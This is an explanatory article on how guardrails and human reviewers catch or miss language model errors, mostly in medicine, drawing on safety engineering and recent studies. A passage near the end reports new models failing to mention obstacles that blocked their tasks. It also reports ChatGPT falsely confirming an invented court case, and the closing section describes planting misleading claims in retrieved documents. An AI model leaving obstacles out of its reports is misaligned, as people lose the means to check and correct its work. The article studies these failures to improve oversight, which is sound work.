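# Undetected errors in language model output: how guardrails and human reviewers are tested, and why missed errors are a separate hazard

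## What an undetected error is, and where it could have been caught

An undetected error in language model output is a wrong, incomplete or unsafe answer that passes every check and that somebody then relies on. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that writes text in response to a request. People use these programs to draft letters to patients, summarise contracts and write software. Where a mistake could do serious harm, an organisation usually has software screen the answer and a person read it before anyone uses it.

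### Why a wrong answer can read like a right one

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or part of a word is likely to come next. It learns to do this by training on an enormous amount of text. The MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, explains in *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* that this method produces plausible-sounding text with no guarantee that it is true.

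A language model can write fluently and still get facts wrong because grammar, tone and the usual shape of a medical letter appear constantly in its training text, while a particular person's date of birth may appear once or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, but nothing in the form of those answers distinguishes them from a correct one.

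The paper also argues mathematically that errors of this sort arise even if the training text has no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to measure progress. Most of these tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

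According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, hallucinations have generally become less likely, but no combination of methods yet makes models reliable enough for critical work.

### What counts as a bad answer

*Hallucination* is the usual name for content that a model states as fact although it is false or has no support in its source. A false statement, such as a wrong dose or an invented court case, is a different fault from an unsupported one, which may well be true. For example, a hospital may want its software to answer only from the hospital's own guidelines, but the software adds a correct fact from somewhere else. Nobody at the hospital has vouched for that fact, and participants in the MHRA workshop thought such additions were especially hard to spot.

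An *omission* is needed information that the output leaves out, or an answer that the system withholds although the information was available. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written instructions for patients leaving hospital, offers a workable test for the first kind. Missing information counts as an omission if the reference text contains it and safe and effective care depends on it.

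Measures against hallucination can increase omissions. AutoMedica, a company in the MHRA's pilot programme, built a tool that answers clinicians' questions from national clinical guidance and withholds an answer when it finds nothing relevant. In 333 tests, an early version produced no hallucinations serious enough to affect a clinical decision, but in 35 of them (10.5%) it reported that it could not answer when the information was there. The MHRA report attributes these omissions to the tool's extreme precautions against hallucination. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model used for comparison, produced six serious hallucinations and no omissions in 80 tests. The two sets of tests differ considerably in size, and AutoMedica later revised the tool, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern of fewer serious hallucinations and more omissions.

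*Unsafe advice* could harm someone who follows it, even if every sentence in it is true. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* graded AI answers about a hip disease from 0 to 3 and counted only grades 2 and 3 as unsafe. Grade 1 covered minor omissions unlikely to delay a medical examination. An answer can also fail to follow its instructions, for example by running to two pages when the doctor asked for three lines. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) lists both unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions among seven kinds of medical error.

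How much an error matters depends on the use. An invented flower in a poetry app does no damage, but an invented dose from a medical chatbot may put someone in hospital. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, draws much the same contrast in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide for developers, and concludes that each organisation has to set its own pass mark. The organisation should set it before testing, so that nobody changes it after seeing the results. For a few subjects, including self-harm, the guide sets the acceptable number of failures in a benchmark test at zero.

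### The path from draft to use

In high-consequence work, an answer typically goes through four steps: a language model generates it, an automated guardrail checks it, a human reviews it, and someone uses it. An invented case shows what can happen at each step.

A woman writes to her clinic through its website nine days after knee replacement surgery. The calf of that leg has become swollen and sore, and she asks what she can do for it. A language model drafts the clinic's replies, and a nurse checks and sends them.

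At the generation stage, the model writes a friendly draft. According to the draft, swelling is common after this operation, and she should rest with the leg raised, use a cold pack, take her usual painkillers, and mention the swelling at next week's appointment. These points all appear in the clinic's advice sheets. But pain and swelling in one calf after surgery can be signs of a blood clot. The draft should include that warning and instructions to see a clinician today and to call an ambulance for chest pain or breathlessness, but it omits all of them.

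The draft then reaches the *guardrail*, an automated check that can block, repair, flag or escalate a model's output before anyone uses it. Escalating means withholding the output and passing the case to a person. Some guardrails are lists of forbidden words. Others rely on a *model judge*, a language model that grades or approves language model output. For example, *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to score answers to patients' questions about their scans, from 1 for an inaccurate answer to 3 for an accurate and comprehensive one. A clinic could use the same scoring to withhold any answer rated below 3 before a patient sees it.

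Suppose this clinic's guardrail checks *grounding*, meaning that every claim in the draft must have support in the advice sheets. The draft passes because all five of its general points are in the sheets, but a good reply would have added three more: the possible clot, the visit today and the ambulance. In the IMDA guide, precision is the share of claims in the answer that are accurate, and completeness is the number of accurate claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer. If the check counts the five points as accurate, the draft's precision is 100% and its completeness is 62.5% (five out of eight).

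Checking the draft for completeness would have exposed the missing warning, but that check requires an expected answer to compare the draft with. Testers write one in advance, but in daily use the clinic has none, because it relies on the model to draft the answer. To catch the omission, a guardrail would have to determine from the patient's message that a warning was needed.

Next comes the nurse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the monitoring of AI output as a search for cues that something is wrong. A misspelt drug name would be a cue. In this draft there is nothing to trip over, because the cue lies in the patient's own message: one calf, nine days after surgery. To catch the error the nurse has to think what the reply should contain, which is a different job from reading what it does contain. (Researchers have planted errors in drafts of this kind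 to see how many physicians catch them.)

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) recounts from human factors research that this bias leads people both to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine did not flag.

The nurse is vulnerable to both, since the draft reads well and the guardrail raised no alarm. The IMDA guide warns that a system can also generate so many outputs that thorough review becomes difficult, even with a person formally in charge. Confident wording may also make errors harder to notice. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* argues that clinicians are less likely to suspect a polished fabrication than an obviously wrong human recommendation, but the study did not measure how clinicians react.

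The nurse sends the reply. The patient reads it, puts her leg up and waits for next week's appointment. The omission becomes an undetected error in the full sense only at this fourth step, use. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate student workers and found that people who rely on language models add checks after they learn of a failure. The clinic would probably have changed something too if anyone had noticed the omission, but nobody did.

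### Four outcomes and three rates

The guardrail and the nurse each look at a draft and either stop it or let it through. Researchers therefore use terms from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to score how well an observer tells a signal from background noise. Every decision has one of four outcomes: the check catches an error, misses an error, passes a good answer or stops a good answer.

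Imagine that the clinic's model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are bad, and that the guardrail sorts them like this:

| | Guardrail stops it | Guardrail passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad draft | 40 (error caught) | 10 (error missed) | 50 |
| Good draft | 95 (good answer stopped) | 855 (good answer passed) | 950 |

The *base rate* is the share of outputs that are bad before any check, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The *miss rate* is the share of bad outputs that the check lets through, here 10 of 50, or 20%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that the check stops or flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%.

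A miss rate of 20% means that a fifth of the bad drafts get through, not that a fifth of the delivered drafts are bad. The clinic cannot calculate its miss rate from its daily records, because they show 135 stopped drafts and 865 passed ones but do not identify the 10 bad drafts among the 865.

When errors are rare, overall accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a check is. The guardrail in the table classifies 895 of 1,000 drafts correctly, or 89.5%. A guardrail that passed every draft would be right on 950 of them, or 95%, but would catch no errors.

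Counting only the errors a check catches makes an overly strict check look good, because a check that stops every draft has a miss rate of zero. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) run into this problem in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, where they design tests of how well job candidates check AI-assisted work. A test that rewards only the errors found also rewards candidates who flag work indiscriminately, so the scoring has to count false alarms too.

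Software can have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that approve or reject recommendations, describes a model with a 99% hit rate and a 58% false alarm rate, which means that it missed 1% of the incorrect recommendations and wrongly rejected 58% of the correct ones. A guardrail with those rates would let through, on average, one bad draft in every two batches of 1,000. It would also hold up 551 of the 950 good drafts in each batch, so the clinic would soon switch it off.

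Many guardrails score content and block whatever scores above a threshold. According to the IMDA guide, lowering the threshold catches more bad content but may also block more good content. A miss rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a guardrail's quality, because its owner could have reduced misses by accepting more false alarms.

False alarms also cause problems at the next step. Of the 135 drafts that the guardrail in the table stops, 95 are good, so a nurse who checks the alarms will find seven in ten groundless. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, frequent false alarms are a common reason people stop relying on an automated aid. Meanwhile, the 865 drafts that passed contain 10 bad ones, about one in 87. The nurse has to stay alert through a long run of good drafts to find each bad one, and how many get past both checks depends on whether the nurse tends to miss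 the same drafts as the guardrail.

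## Why an error nobody notices is treated as a separate hazard

If the clinic's software had crashed when the knee patient's message came in, the nurse would have read the message and written a reply, and the crash would have delayed the reply by a few minutes. The fluent draft was worse because it gave nobody a reason to step in. Engineers who design gas alarms and cockpit instruments have for decades tracked obvious faults separately from hidden ones.

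### Detected and undetected failures

IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic equipment used to keep people safe. Under the standard, a failure is dangerous if it stops the equipment from protecting people when they need it. A gas alarm that can no longer sense gas has failed dangerously. Engineers call a false alarm a safe failure, although it is still a nuisance.

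Much of this equipment tests itself while it runs, and the tests find some of the dangerous failures. *Diagnostic coverage* (DC) is the share they find. A manufacturer's glossary entry, Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, quotes the standard's definition and splits the rate of dangerous failures, λD, into a detected part, λDD, and an undetected part, λDU:

DC = λDD / λD

λDU = (1 − DC) × λD

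In a hypothetical plant with 1,000 gas alarms, ten fail dangerously each year. With a diagnostic coverage of 90%, the self-tests find nine of these failures and miss one. If a technician replaces each alarm within eight hours of learning that it is faulty, the nine detected failures add up to at most 72 hours without protection. The tenth alarm looks normal until somebody tests it by hand. If that happens once a year, the alarm will have been dead for six months on average, or 4,380 hours. The undetected failure therefore accounts for at least 98% of the time without protection.

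The plant could buy better alarms or better self-tests. Alarms that fail half as often would cut the unprotected time from 4,452 hours a year to 2,226. Raising the diagnostic coverage from 90% to 99% would cut it to about 517. (Real calculations have more terms, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the sixth part of the standard, includes a worked example of diagnostic coverage.)

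The same formula applies to the clinic's guardrail. Diagnostic coverage is one minus the miss rate, so a guardrail that catches 40 of 50 bad drafts has a coverage of 80%. It misses the other 20%. Since 5% of all drafts are bad, the undetected errors are 1% of all drafts, which is the ten shown in the table.

The comparison is limited because the standard's definition concerns hardware, which tends to fail at random and at a fairly steady rate. A language model can make the same mistake every time someone asks a certain kind of question, and a nurse's attention varies over a shift, so a miss rate measured in one month may not apply to the next.

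The gas alarms also get an annual inspection, while nobody at the clinic reviews letters after sending them. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a Norwegian guide to reliability calculations, treats a real demand on the equipment as another kind of test, since a gas leak will reveal a dead alarm. In the knee patient's case, the blood clot is the event that reveals the error.

### The detection score and its critics

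Many industries assess risks with *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). A team lists the ways a product or process could fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity and for how often it is likely to happen. A third score, for detection, runs from 1 (existing checks will almost certainly catch the fault) to 10 (they will almost certainly miss it). Traditionally, the team multiplies the three scores into a *risk priority number* and deals with the failures that have the highest numbers first.

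Suppose the clinic's managers score two faults in its drafts. They give a missing blood clot warning 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 9 for detection, which multiply to a risk priority number of 162. Wrong opening hours get 3, 6 and 5, which makes 90. The team then lowers the detection score for the missing warning from 9 to 3 because a nurse reads every draft, although nobody has tested whether nurses notice missing warnings. The warning's risk priority number falls to 54, and wrong opening hours now rank first.

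Critics of the method object first to multiplying the scores, which are only rankings. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three rankings doesn't measure anything in particular. Multiplying also lets a low score for detection offset a high one for severity, as it does at the clinic. In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, replaced the risk priority number in their joint FMEA handbook with a table that gives most weight to severity, then to frequency, and least to detection.

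That answers the complaint about arithmetic, but the detection score can still be a guess. A team can usually find records of how often a part has broken, but records of faults that nobody noticed are harder to find.

### Blank displays and misleading ones

Aviation regulators instead make detection part of the description of the fault. *AC 25-11B* (2014) is US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for companies seeking approval for the electronic displays in an airliner's cockpit. It separates wrong data that the system flags, or that the crew can easily spot, from wrong data that the crew will probably take to be correct. The FAA calls the second kind misleading.

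Each fault gets a class according to how bad its effects could be. The classes that matter here are major, hazardous and catastrophic, in rising order, and the worse the class, the rarer the fault has to be. A catastrophic one must be "extremely improbable". The guidance gives these examples:

| Information | Display lost | Display misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (pitch and roll), primary displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
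| Altitude, primary displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Required readings for more than one engine | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Navigation | Major | Major to hazardous |
| Vertical speed | Major | Major |
| Crew alerts | Major | Major |

Pilots flying in cloud can't see the horizon, so they depend on their primary attitude displays to know which way up they are. If those displays go blank, the pilots know at once and turn to a standby instrument. But if both displays show the same wrong horizon, the pilots have little reason to look at the standby.

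According to the FAA, losing the engine readings on more than one engine will typically lead the crew to abandon a takeoff at high speed, which the agency has usually classed as hazardous. If a display shows more thrust than the engines are producing, however, the crew may continue the takeoff, and the aircraft can run off the end of the runway or hit an obstacle beyond it. The FAA rates this error as catastrophic and, according to a footnote in its guidance, has kept that rating after debating it "numerous times".

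Misleading airspeed readings on both primary displays are listed as catastrophic when the aircraft has also lost its stall warning or its overspeed warning. Either warning could alert the crew to a problem even while the displays looked normal.

A blank display is a milder fault than a misleading one only while the pilots have something else to look at. Losing every attitude display, including the standby, is also catastrophic. For heading, the order can even reverse, since losing all the heading displays in the cockpit is rated catastrophic, while misleading headings on both pilots' primary displays are rated major to hazardous.

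The same condition applies to software that withholds an answer when it is unsure, as AutoMedica's tool did. Withholding an answer is safer than making one up if the clinician can look elsewhere in time. But for a patient alone at night with no other source of advice, getting no answer can also be dangerous.

One entry in the FAA's tables, for cockpit displays that show written procedures for the crew to follow, is especially close to what language models do. The FAA rates a misleading procedure anywhere from major to catastrophic, depending on the procedure. The tables are examples from earlier approvals, and the FAA still expects each manufacturer to assess its own design.

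The guidance also says that once a system detects a fault, the display should remove the bad reading or put an X through it, so that the crew can't use it by mistake. The processor that produced the bad reading should not be the one that flags or removes it. The FAA extends this caution to two processors of the same type, because whatever causes an error in one may cause the same error in the other. The same problem may arise when people use one language model to check another.

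### What happens when the wrong reading is a piece of text

A language model's wrong answers are not marked as wrong. When a draft is bad, the nurse at the clinic can write the reply instead, ask a doctor or phone the patient, but each of these fallbacks depends on somebody noticing that the draft is bad.

Participants in the MHRA workshop argued that missing information can sometimes do at least as much harm as false information, especially if the clinician doesn't know that anything is missing.

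The workshop participants also expected the risk to rise when many people receive the same output, for example at a large meeting. They were concerned that false information could enter medical records and affect later research as well as the patient's care.

In the knee patient's case, the clinic could file its reply in her record, and the surgeon could ask the model to summarise that record before next week's appointment. The summary would say that she reported swelling common after surgery and was advised to rest the leg. A guardrail that checks whether the summary is grounded in the record would pass it, because the error from the draft reply is now part of the record.

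Some of the best documented cases come from the courts. In Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers for an injured passenger submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT had said yes. He relied on the arrangement the FAA advises against, in which the machine that produced the bad reading also checks it. The airline's lawyers searched for the decisions and couldn't find them. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

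Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented citations and similar AI errors. It held several hundred decisions by the end of 2025. The database includes only errors that somebody caught, so it can show that the problem is widespread but not how large it is.

Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch. Opposing lawyers have every reason to look for them, and can find out in a few minutes that a case doesn't exist, though it takes longer to discover that a real case doesn't support the argument it is cited for. When the error is in a letter to a patient, there is no opposing lawyer to look for it.

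In the Air Canada case, the error reached a customer directly. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the reduction after travel, as another page of its website explained. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew and applied for the reduction, and the airline refused.

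Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy because the chatbot's answer included a link to it. A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and it ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

A customer could in principle have detected the error by following the link, but one who trusts the answer has no reason to do so. The error became known because Moffatt acted on the answer, lost money and had kept a screenshot. In the Norwegian handbook's terms, a real demand served as the test. A customer who read the same answer and never applied for the refund would have left no sign that it was wrong.

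Language models increasingly carry out whole tasks, such as writing a program or preparing a set of accounts, and then report on what they did. In that report, the model can alert people to errors they might otherwise miss. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its November 2026 announcement of two new models, OpenAI disclosed that in two tests the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

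Suppose a bookkeeper uses a model to add up a year's invoices from twelve monthly files, and the March file is missing. If the output mentions the missing file, the bookkeeper can find it and run the task again. If the output instead presents the sum of the other eleven months as the year's total, that total is wrong even if the arithmetic is correct, and the bookkeeper has no warning of the error.

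Two tests give limited support for a general conclusion, and the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report on the models in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he interprets similar scores as a sign of decline.

OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can evidently report obstacles when told to. But a company that uses the models through another product may not have those instructions, and it won't be able to tell from the reports whether obstacles were omitted.

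### Whether a user's ability to notice errors is part of the risk

The MHRA workshop, held online on 28 February 2025, brought together clinicians, regulators, researchers and people from industry. Its report summarises their discussion and doesn't set out formal MHRA policy. According to the report, current risk frameworks "do not account for how well users can detect hallucinations", or for the setting in which people use the text.

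The participants considered both important because medical software of this kind depends heavily on the person who reads its output. They also acknowledged that even experienced reviewers may miss errors. They were even less confident that anyone was managing the risk when a process removes the reviewer.

Some members of the group proposed sorting uses into three tiers:

- "No-Go Areas" are uses where errors could have severe consequences. The software should not operate there without human oversight.
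- "Caution Zones" include writing and summarising clinical documents, with close human supervision.
- "Safe Zones" include administrative support, help with clinical research, and patient engagement.

The tiers are a reasonable way to decide where regulators should look first, but they do little about the gap the workshop identified. They sort uses mainly by how much harm an error could do and don't account for how likely anyone is to notice it. The remedy in both the top and middle tiers is a human overseer, although nobody knows in advance how many errors that person will miss. Patient engagement is also an odd fit for a safe zone, since it could include the reply to the knee patient.

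A risk manager might object that the frameworks already cover detection, so a separate score would count it twice. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. A bad draft harms nobody if a nurse catches it, so on this view the probability of harm already reflects how often nurses catch bad drafts.

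The objection is correct as a point about definitions. A team that estimates how often an error will harm somebody, allowing for the checks, and then multiplies the result by a detection score has counted detection twice. But estimating the probability of harm still requires knowing how often the model errs, how often the reader misses the error, and how often a missed error hurts someone. The manufacturer can measure the model's error rate in its own laboratory, but how often readers miss errors depends on who is reading and under what conditions.

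Two hypothetical clinics use the same software, and 100 bad drafts reach the nurse at each one every year. The nurse at the first clinic has five minutes for each draft and misses 30 of the bad ones, while the nurse at the second has twenty seconds and misses 90. If one missed error in ten harms a patient, three patients are harmed at the first clinic and nine at the second, even though the software's error rate is the same at both. A manufacturer that enters a single probability of harm in its risk file has assumed a miss rate, and neither clinic can tell what that rate is unless the file gives it separately.

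The workshop participants thought ISO 14971 was a useful foundation but asked for additional guidance specific to AI. Their suggested measures included the percentage of outputs that contain hallucinations and the clinical importance of each hallucination. They also proposed studying how much a product's explanations help people detect hallucinations once the product is in use. Experts can assess the first two by reviewing outputs, but the third requires observing people at work and knowing independently which outputs were wrong.

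## How automated guardrails check an answer, and what they miss

The knee patient's clinic used a guardrail that compared the draft with the clinic's advice sheets. Other guardrails apply fixed rules, such as a list of drug names, or have a second language model grade the draft. Each kind compares the draft with a different standard and misses errors that the comparison doesn't reveal, so the choice of guardrail largely determines which errors reach the nurse.

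### Fixed rules

The simplest guardrails are rules that a programmer writes in advance. They always produce the same result for the same draft, and when they block a draft, anyone can look up the reason.

Guardrails are well suited to drug safety work. When a patient has a bad reaction to a medicine, the manufacturer has to keep a record of the case, and a language model can turn the form and the doctor's notes into a readable account. Developers have built a prototype for this task with guardrails at several points. Before the model starts, software holds back documents that are too unusual, because a model given a misfiled invoice may still write a fluent account of a reaction that never happened. After the model writes its account, another check looks for wrong drug names and wrong terms for the reaction. The system also shows the reader the model's uncertainty about the text.

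Suppose a report names hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, but the model's account of it names hydralazine, a blood pressure drug. Both are real medicines and the sentence reads well with either, so a tired reader could easily miss the switch. Software that compares the drug names in the two texts will catch it every time.

The name check is based on the hospital concept of a "never event", an error so serious and so preventable that it should never happen, such as operating on the wrong leg. The developers wanted a rule that excludes such errors altogether, because a better model would only make them rarer.

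But such a rule catches very few kinds of error. If a report mentions two medicines and the account gives the wrong one as the cause, comparing names won't reveal the mistake, because every name in the account also appears in the report.

In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) apply fixed rules to medical advice in general. Software of this kind can't follow the meaning of an answer, so their system makes the model fill in a form, called a safety card, alongside each one. On the card the model states what type of answer it is giving, how confident it is, what information is missing and whether the case should go to a clinician. It also lists any risks, the tools it used (such as a search of the patient's record) and the patient's identification number. Five checks, which the researchers call gates, then examine the answer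 and the card:

- The schema gate checks that the card is in the right format, with every field present.
- The authority gate keeps the model within its role. A message to a patient may not contain a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation, and an answer labelled as general education fails if it includes a specific dose. If the model recommends seeking care, the answer has to contain one of 14 phrases that tell the patient to do so.
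- The completeness gate rejects a diagnosis or treatment recommendation if the model has listed missing information on the card. It can also require the model to escalate when its confidence is low, and to ask a question or escalate when the facts of the case contradict each other.
- The tool gate checks that the model looked up the right patient. It also requires at least one looked-up source behind any diagnosis or treatment recommendation.
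- The metamorphic gate compares the model's answers to two versions of the same case. If someone deletes a test result from the case, for example, the answer should not become more specific. This gate needs a second version of the case, so it is more useful in testing than in daily work.

The system immediately blocks an answer that has the wrong patient number, because an action on the wrong patient may be impossible to undo. For most other failures, it sends the answer back to the model with instructions for repair. If two repairs fail, it escalates the case.

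Rules about a model's role help keep a product to its intended purpose. The regulator MHRA warns in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) that products built on language models may start doing things outside that purpose if they lack active guardrails. For instance, a note-taking tool might start suggesting diagnoses, although nobody has tested it for that.

The completeness gate depends on the model to report what is missing, so it might not have protected the knee patient. A model that missed the possibility of a blood clot would leave it out of both the card and the reply. If the model also labelled the reply as general education and reported high confidence, the draft would probably pass.

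Wu and colleagues tested the gates on five language models, using 200 invented cases spread evenly over eight kinds of harm, such as missed emergencies and medication errors. They counted how many answers broke a rule in each of two arrangements. In the first, a clinician is available, and when the gates block or escalate an answer, the user gets a fixed message instead, such as "Please consult your healthcare provider". In the second, no clinician is available and the user sees the answer anyway. The researchers included the second arrangement to find out how well each model can repair its own answers, not to propose it as a way to run a clinic.

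The results below are for the version of the system that the researchers recommend:

| Model | Break a rule with no gates | Pass the gates | Break a rule and reach the user, clinician available | Break a rule and reach the user, no clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 51.5% | 2.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 65% | 1% | 35% |
| Meditron 7B | 24% | 81% | 3.5% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 98.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
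| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 99.5% | 1% | 1% |

With a clinician available, all five models look fairly safe, but they create different amounts of work. Clinicians would have to take over nearly half of Qwen's cases but only 1.5% of Sonnet's. Without a clinician, the result depends on whether the model can repair its answers. Fewer than 10% of Qwen's repairs succeeded, largely because the repair process needs a valid card and Qwen often produced an invalid one. Llama was much better at repairs, but it gave the wrong patient number so often that the gates blocked about a third of its answers outright.

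The system can also reach a violation rate of zero by blocking almost every answer. On HealthBench Hard, a separate set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations, the gates let through only 9.8% of Llama 8B's answers, and none of those broke a rule.

A broken rule doesn't always mean dangerous advice, so a rise in rule-breaking can look like a safety problem when it is mostly a formatting problem. After Llama 8B received extra training on 1,920 examples, its rate of rule-breaking rose by 13 to 38 percentage points on three tests. The model had become worse at formatting the card, but its clinical reasoning had not deteriorated. Another 400 training examples fixed the formatting.

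The researchers added the parts of the system one at a time to measure what each contributed. Extra instructions on how to repair a card raised the share of Qwen's answers that passed from 21.5% to 51.5%, with no increase in rule-breaking. A statistical model for predicting which answers were risky added nothing. Given one bad answer and one good one, it assigned the higher risk to the bad one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Organisations that stack several guardrails could use the same method to find out which ones improve the results.

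These figures measure only whether answers followed the rules, so Wu and colleagues also asked an emergency physician to review 50 outputs without knowing what the gates had decided. The outputs came from a larger test of Llama 70B on 2,935 cases based on real patients at three hospitals. In that test, the gates let through 98% of the answers, and none of the delivered answers broke a rule.

The physician rated 5 of the 30 answers in the sample that the gates had allowed as potentially harmful, 2 of them at the highest level of severity. All five contained faulty clinical reasoning. The mistakes included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug, all of which a model can make even when it completes the card perfectly.

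With a sample of only 30, the true share of harmful answers could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%. A second physician might also have rated some answers differently. But even 7% is well above the zero that the rules produced.

The gates had stopped the other 20 outputs in the review and replaced each with a fixed message. The physician saw only these messages, and rated none as harmful and all as lacking critical information. Nobody rated the original answers, so the review can't show how many of the 20 were false alarms.

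### Answering only from approved sources

Another way to prevent errors is to limit what the model can draw on. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software searches a collection of approved documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which bases its answer on them.

AutoMedica's tool, SmartGuideline, works this way and withholds an answer when the search finds nothing relevant. It searches guidance from NICE, the body that sets clinical guidelines in England, together with material from the British National Formulary, a standard reference on medicines, and it cites the passages it used. It also always picks the most likely next word, which keeps its answers consistent. When AutoMedica put 1,000 questions to the tool ten times each, the answers differed mostly in their wording. (Consistency makes a tool easier to test, but a tool can also give the same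 wrong answer ten times.)

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) compares two versions of SmartGuideline with GPT-4o:

| Test | Tool | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | SmartGuideline | 0 of 413 | 35 of 413 (8.5%) |
| Early version | GPT-4o | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 0 of 80 |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 0 of 436 | 5 of 436 (1.1%) |
| Later version | GPT-4o | 23 of 436 (5.3%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

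The regulator's earlier workshop report gives an omission rate of 10.5%, based on the same 35 omissions but 333 tests of SmartGuideline instead of 413. The difference of 80 equals the number of GPT-4o tests, so somebody may have added those to SmartGuideline's total by mistake. With either total, the early version's omission rate is far higher than GPT-4o's.

Many of the questions in the early test were about medicines, but the tool could search only NICE guidelines. It also struggled with small changes in wording. AutoMedica added medicines data, and omissions fell to about GPT-4o's level. The tool still had trouble with some phrasings. For example, it could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but it gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

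The later test is good evidence that the approach reduces hallucinations. Doctors used one system or the other without knowing which, and people checked all 872 outputs by hand. However, the questions came from NICE guidance and the British National Formulary, the same sources the tool searches. In practice, doctors will also ask about things those sources don't cover.

A result of zero in 436 also doesn't rule out some hallucinations. If the tool hallucinated in 0.7% of its answers, or 70 in every 10,000, a test of this size would still find none about one time in twenty.

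Of GPT-4o's 23 hallucinations, 12 gave correct information that the source material didn't support, 8 cited the wrong guideline and 7 were factually wrong, with some answers in more than one group. All 23 matter to a hospital that wants every answer to come from approved guidance. For a hospital mainly concerned about false statements, SmartGuideline's advantage is smaller, with no factually wrong answers against GPT-4o's 7.

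Other RAG systems do hallucinate. OncoFlow, a product in the same pilot that matches cancer patients with treatment guidelines, had a hallucination rate of 3.4%. It tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps. When its search failed or there was little evidence, as with rare tumours, it risked making confident but unsupported suggestions. The developer responded by flagging uncertain outputs for a person to review.

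The pilot report says SmartGuideline's omissions carry "no associated clinical risk", on the grounds that a clinician who receives no answer has no information on which to base a decision. An omission is harmless if the clinician realises that the tool has failed and looks up the guideline.

But a withheld answer can mislead if it comes with the wrong explanation. According to MHRA's workshop report, when the early version omitted an answer, it displayed a message that it lacked sufficient information. A doctor who asks for the referral criteria for leg ulcers and gets that message may conclude that the guidance has none, and decide not to refer the patient. A blank screen would be safer because it would imply nothing about the guidance. A message that the search had failed and the doctor should check the guideline directly would also be safer.

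The overall comparison depends on how the regulator scores omissions. The pilot report multiplies a likelihood score by a severity score, which gives GPT-4o 3 × 3 = 9 and SmartGuideline 2 × 1 = 2. If an omission that misleads a doctor were rated as severe as one of GPT-4o's hallucinations, SmartGuideline would score 2 × 3 = 6.

The tests also counted an omission only when the tool gave no answer at all. A reply like the one to the knee patient would have counted as neither an omission nor a hallucination.

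Retrieval also passes on any errors in the documents. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted misleading claims in some of the documents a model could retrieve. One planted passage cited an invented consensus of international experts that a treatment had no risks. The researchers then held four-step conversations with the model. In one, the user asked about the benefits of vitamin D, then whether high doses are safe, then why the sources disagree, and finally how much to take.

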